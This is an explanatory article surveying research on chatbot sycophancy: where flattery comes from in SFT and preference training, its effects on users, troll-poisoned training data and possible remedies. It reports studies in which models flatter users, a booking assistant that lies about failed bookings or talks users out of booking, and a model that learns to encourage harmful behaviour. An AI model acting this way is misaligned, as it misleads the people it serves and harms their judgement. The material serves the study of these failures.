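Preference training raised flattery scores in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The models already had most of their flattery after SFT, and flattery in advice had risen sharply by then in all three models. The largest increase after SFT on any test was 11.7 points, when OLMo 3 was trained on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

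Yang and colleagues report that the SFT models had at least 92% of the flattery found after preference training. This slightly overstates the share on the opinion test, where a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. If only the score above 50% counts as flattery, Tülu 3 after SFT still had 83% of the flattery it showed after preference training.

The researchers also looked for flattery in the training data. They compared each model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and used the difference to score examples from each stage. SFT and preference examples had similar scores in two of the three models, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all used in SFT. High-scoring examples often contained cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased".

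This doesn't mean that human writers are more flattering than human raters. Stronger models that had learned from preferences wrote many of the SFT examples, so the small models may have picked up by imitation flattery that originally came from comparisons. Yang and colleagues couldn't check this, because the stronger models' developers haven't published their training data. In the human preferences that Sharma and colleagues studied, raters directly rewarded agreement with the user, so both stages probably contribute to flattery.

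### What else imitation passes on

Demonstrations can also teach a model to sound more certain than it should. Suppose 100 cat owners each ask a vet whether a different plant is poisonous. The vet answers "Yes, keep it away" for 70 plants and "No, it's safe" for 30. A model can learn to give the same answers if it can distinguish the poisonous plants from the safe ones. Otherwise, it gets the lowest loss by answering "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time, both in the vet's confident words. It would then be right about similar new plants 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

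A model trained to imitate a vet who never needed to write "I'm not sure" would never write it either, because giving those words any probability would raise its loss. The vet could add some uncertain answers, but would have to know which questions the model can't answer correctly. A rater can deal with the problem more easily, by preferring an honest "I'm not sure" to a wrong answer. But the rater has to recognise that the answer is wrong, and existing reward models tend to penalise hedging even when the answer is correct.

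Raghavendra and colleagues trained a model on LIMA's examples, and it had a similar weakness. An AI judge usually preferred its maths answers, although most of them were wrong.

A model that imitates demonstrations copies the writers' biases. If most of the writers recommend expensive pet food, the model will too, whether or not the food is better. Raters who share the bias wouldn't correct it.

### Hostile users

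Messages from the public are a cheap source of demonstrations, but some users deliberately try to teach a chatbot to behave badly. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, had crowdworkers check 527 messages that users had sent to BlenderBot 3. The workers judged 31% of the messages to be poor, and 42% of the poor ones (about 13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate.

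To measure how much damage trolls can do, Ju and colleagues simulated users who labeled messages as safe or unsafe, then trained a classifier with 128 million parameters on 200 of these examples. When all the users were honest, it misclassified 4% of new messages. They then had trolls supply half of the examples and tried several filters. To find suspicious examples, they trained a classifier on part of the data and checked where it disagreed with the users' labels in the rest. They treated users as suspicious if the classifier disagreed with too many of their labels.

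| Examples removed | Error when trolls flip 80% of labels | Error when trolls send only toxic messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious examples | 19% | 31% |
| All examples from suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 28% |
| All troll examples, using the true labels | 8% | 5% |

Filtering based on a user's whole record helped a lot against trolls who flipped their labels, as long as the filter also removed individual bad examples from other users. But every filter in the table made things worse when the trolls sent only toxic messages and marked them safe, probably because the classifier used for filtering was trained on the same misleading labels.

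The trolls in the last column are the most relevant to imitation, because a chatbot that learns from its users' messages treats every message as acceptable, as if someone had marked it safe. The percentages don't carry over directly, since the test measured a classifier's errors rather than a chatbot's replies. A hostile demonstration may do more damage than a hostile rating because it also supplies the exact words to imitate. Ju and colleagues found that methods using a user's whole record also improved troll detection in the real BlenderBot 3 conversations.

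### Which method narrows the variety of replies?

A chatbot that always gives the same kind of reply can become dull even if each reply is good. In theory, imitation keeps the variety of the people it copies, while strong optimisation against a reward model removes it. The effect can be measured as an effective number of replies,

$$2^H, \qquad H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

which is 3 if a model uses three replies equally often and 1 if it always gives the same one.

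In the earlier example, ten annotators answered the owner of a shedding cat with reply A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A model that imitates them has an effective number of replies of 2.5. With RLHF at β = 1, the number rises to 3.0 because training makes the rare reply C more common. It falls to 2.3 at β = 0.5 and drops to 1.2 at β = 0.25, where the model gives reply C about 95% of the time. As β decreases, training on comparisons can therefore increase variety at first and then reduce it.

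Experiments suggest that RLHF usually reduces variety overall. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Robert Kirk, Ishita Mediratta and others, 2023) found that RLHF produced less varied text than SFT but coped better with unfamiliar inputs. The tasks were summarising and following instructions, so the size of the loss may be different in conversation. Variety also depends on how the developer chooses the final reply. Even a model trained only on demonstrations loses all its variety if it always returns the most probable reply.

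### What flattery does to users

The best evidence on the effects of flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of harmful acts. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time.

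The researchers then ran three randomized experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised their behaviour. On seven-point scales, those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship than those with the critical one. But they also rated its replies as 9% better and were 13% more inclined to use it again, so a developer who optimised for either of those two measures would have chosen the supportive chatbot.

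Changing the chatbot's tone from warm to neutral did not reduce the effect on people's judgement. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but the effect on their judgement was no smaller, so warning labels may do little to help.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, so some of the difference may have come from the criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by including a neutral chatbot that presented several views without taking sides. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

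People who used the flattering chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

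In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. A single question about which chatbot people want to keep talking to, like the one used to measure engagingness, does not capture this difference in reasons.

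### Heavy use and well-being

Both of these studies randomized the chatbot's style, so they are good evidence that flattery itself has effects. They did not randomize how much people used the chatbot, and neither did a four-week randomized trial by Fang and others, which *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises. That trial found no significant effect of its assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to have problems controlling their use.

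The link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial. Heavy use might make people lonely, lonely people might use chatbots more, or both. Researchers could test these explanations by randomly encouraging some people to use a chatbot less and then comparing the groups' well-being. Until then, we can't tell from a long conversation whether a chatbot is harming or helping its user.

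### Filters and written principles

A developer who trains on user ratings can have another model remove harmful conversations first. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as this filter, harmful behaviour often decreased but sometimes took a subtler form. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data was less effective. In the therapy conversations, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data, although its scores on public safety tests improved.

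Written principles give a reward model or AI judge an explicit standard. Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it. Best-of-N sampling consistently selected less flattering replies with this request than without it.

However, the choice of principles can affect how much a model flatters users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as empathy and supportiveness, and used an AI judge to turn them into scoring rules. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rules that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so developers need to test a kind-sounding principle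 before relying on it.

Adding information about the user can undo some of this work after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inserting a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. This is more than twice the effect of the scoring rules, although the two experiments used different models.

A more direct remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing such agreement:

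$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the garlic example, λ is 0.1 × ln 7.4, or 0.20, which exactly cancels the raters' preference for praise. The researchers have not used their formula to train a model, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced flattery under best-of-N sampling. The hard part is detecting agreement reliably, because a chatbot might learn to avoid saying "yes" while still implying that garlic is a good idea.

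### Expert raters and written corrections

Expert raters should notice mistakes that crowdworkers miss. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests how much a perfectly accurate judge could help. They instructed a model to flatter users, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception, and compared two ways of picking the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model still picked a flattering reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, which always chose a truthful reply if there was one, reduced this to about 25%. Real experts would reduce it less because they sometimes make mistakes.

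In the remaining 25%, none of the 4,096 replies was truthful, so even a perfect judge could not have chosen a truthful one. A written correction can help in these cases because an expert can supply the missing answer.

Meta's annotators combined comparisons with rewrites to keep AI characters in their roles. They deliberately challenged a character, marked replies that broke its instructions, and wrote a new reply if both options failed. Nie and colleagues report that instruction following rose from 59.2% to 84.8% over the project, but other changes in training may have contributed, and a character can follow its instructions without being honest or safe. Diamante's rise in safety scores is also hard to interpret, because incoherent replies automatically counted as unsafe. A more direct test would start with replies in which a chatbot endorsed a dangerous mistake. Experts would correct half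 of them and only compare drafts for the rest. Researchers would then train a version of the chatbot on each kind of feedback and measure how often each version warns users about new mistakes.
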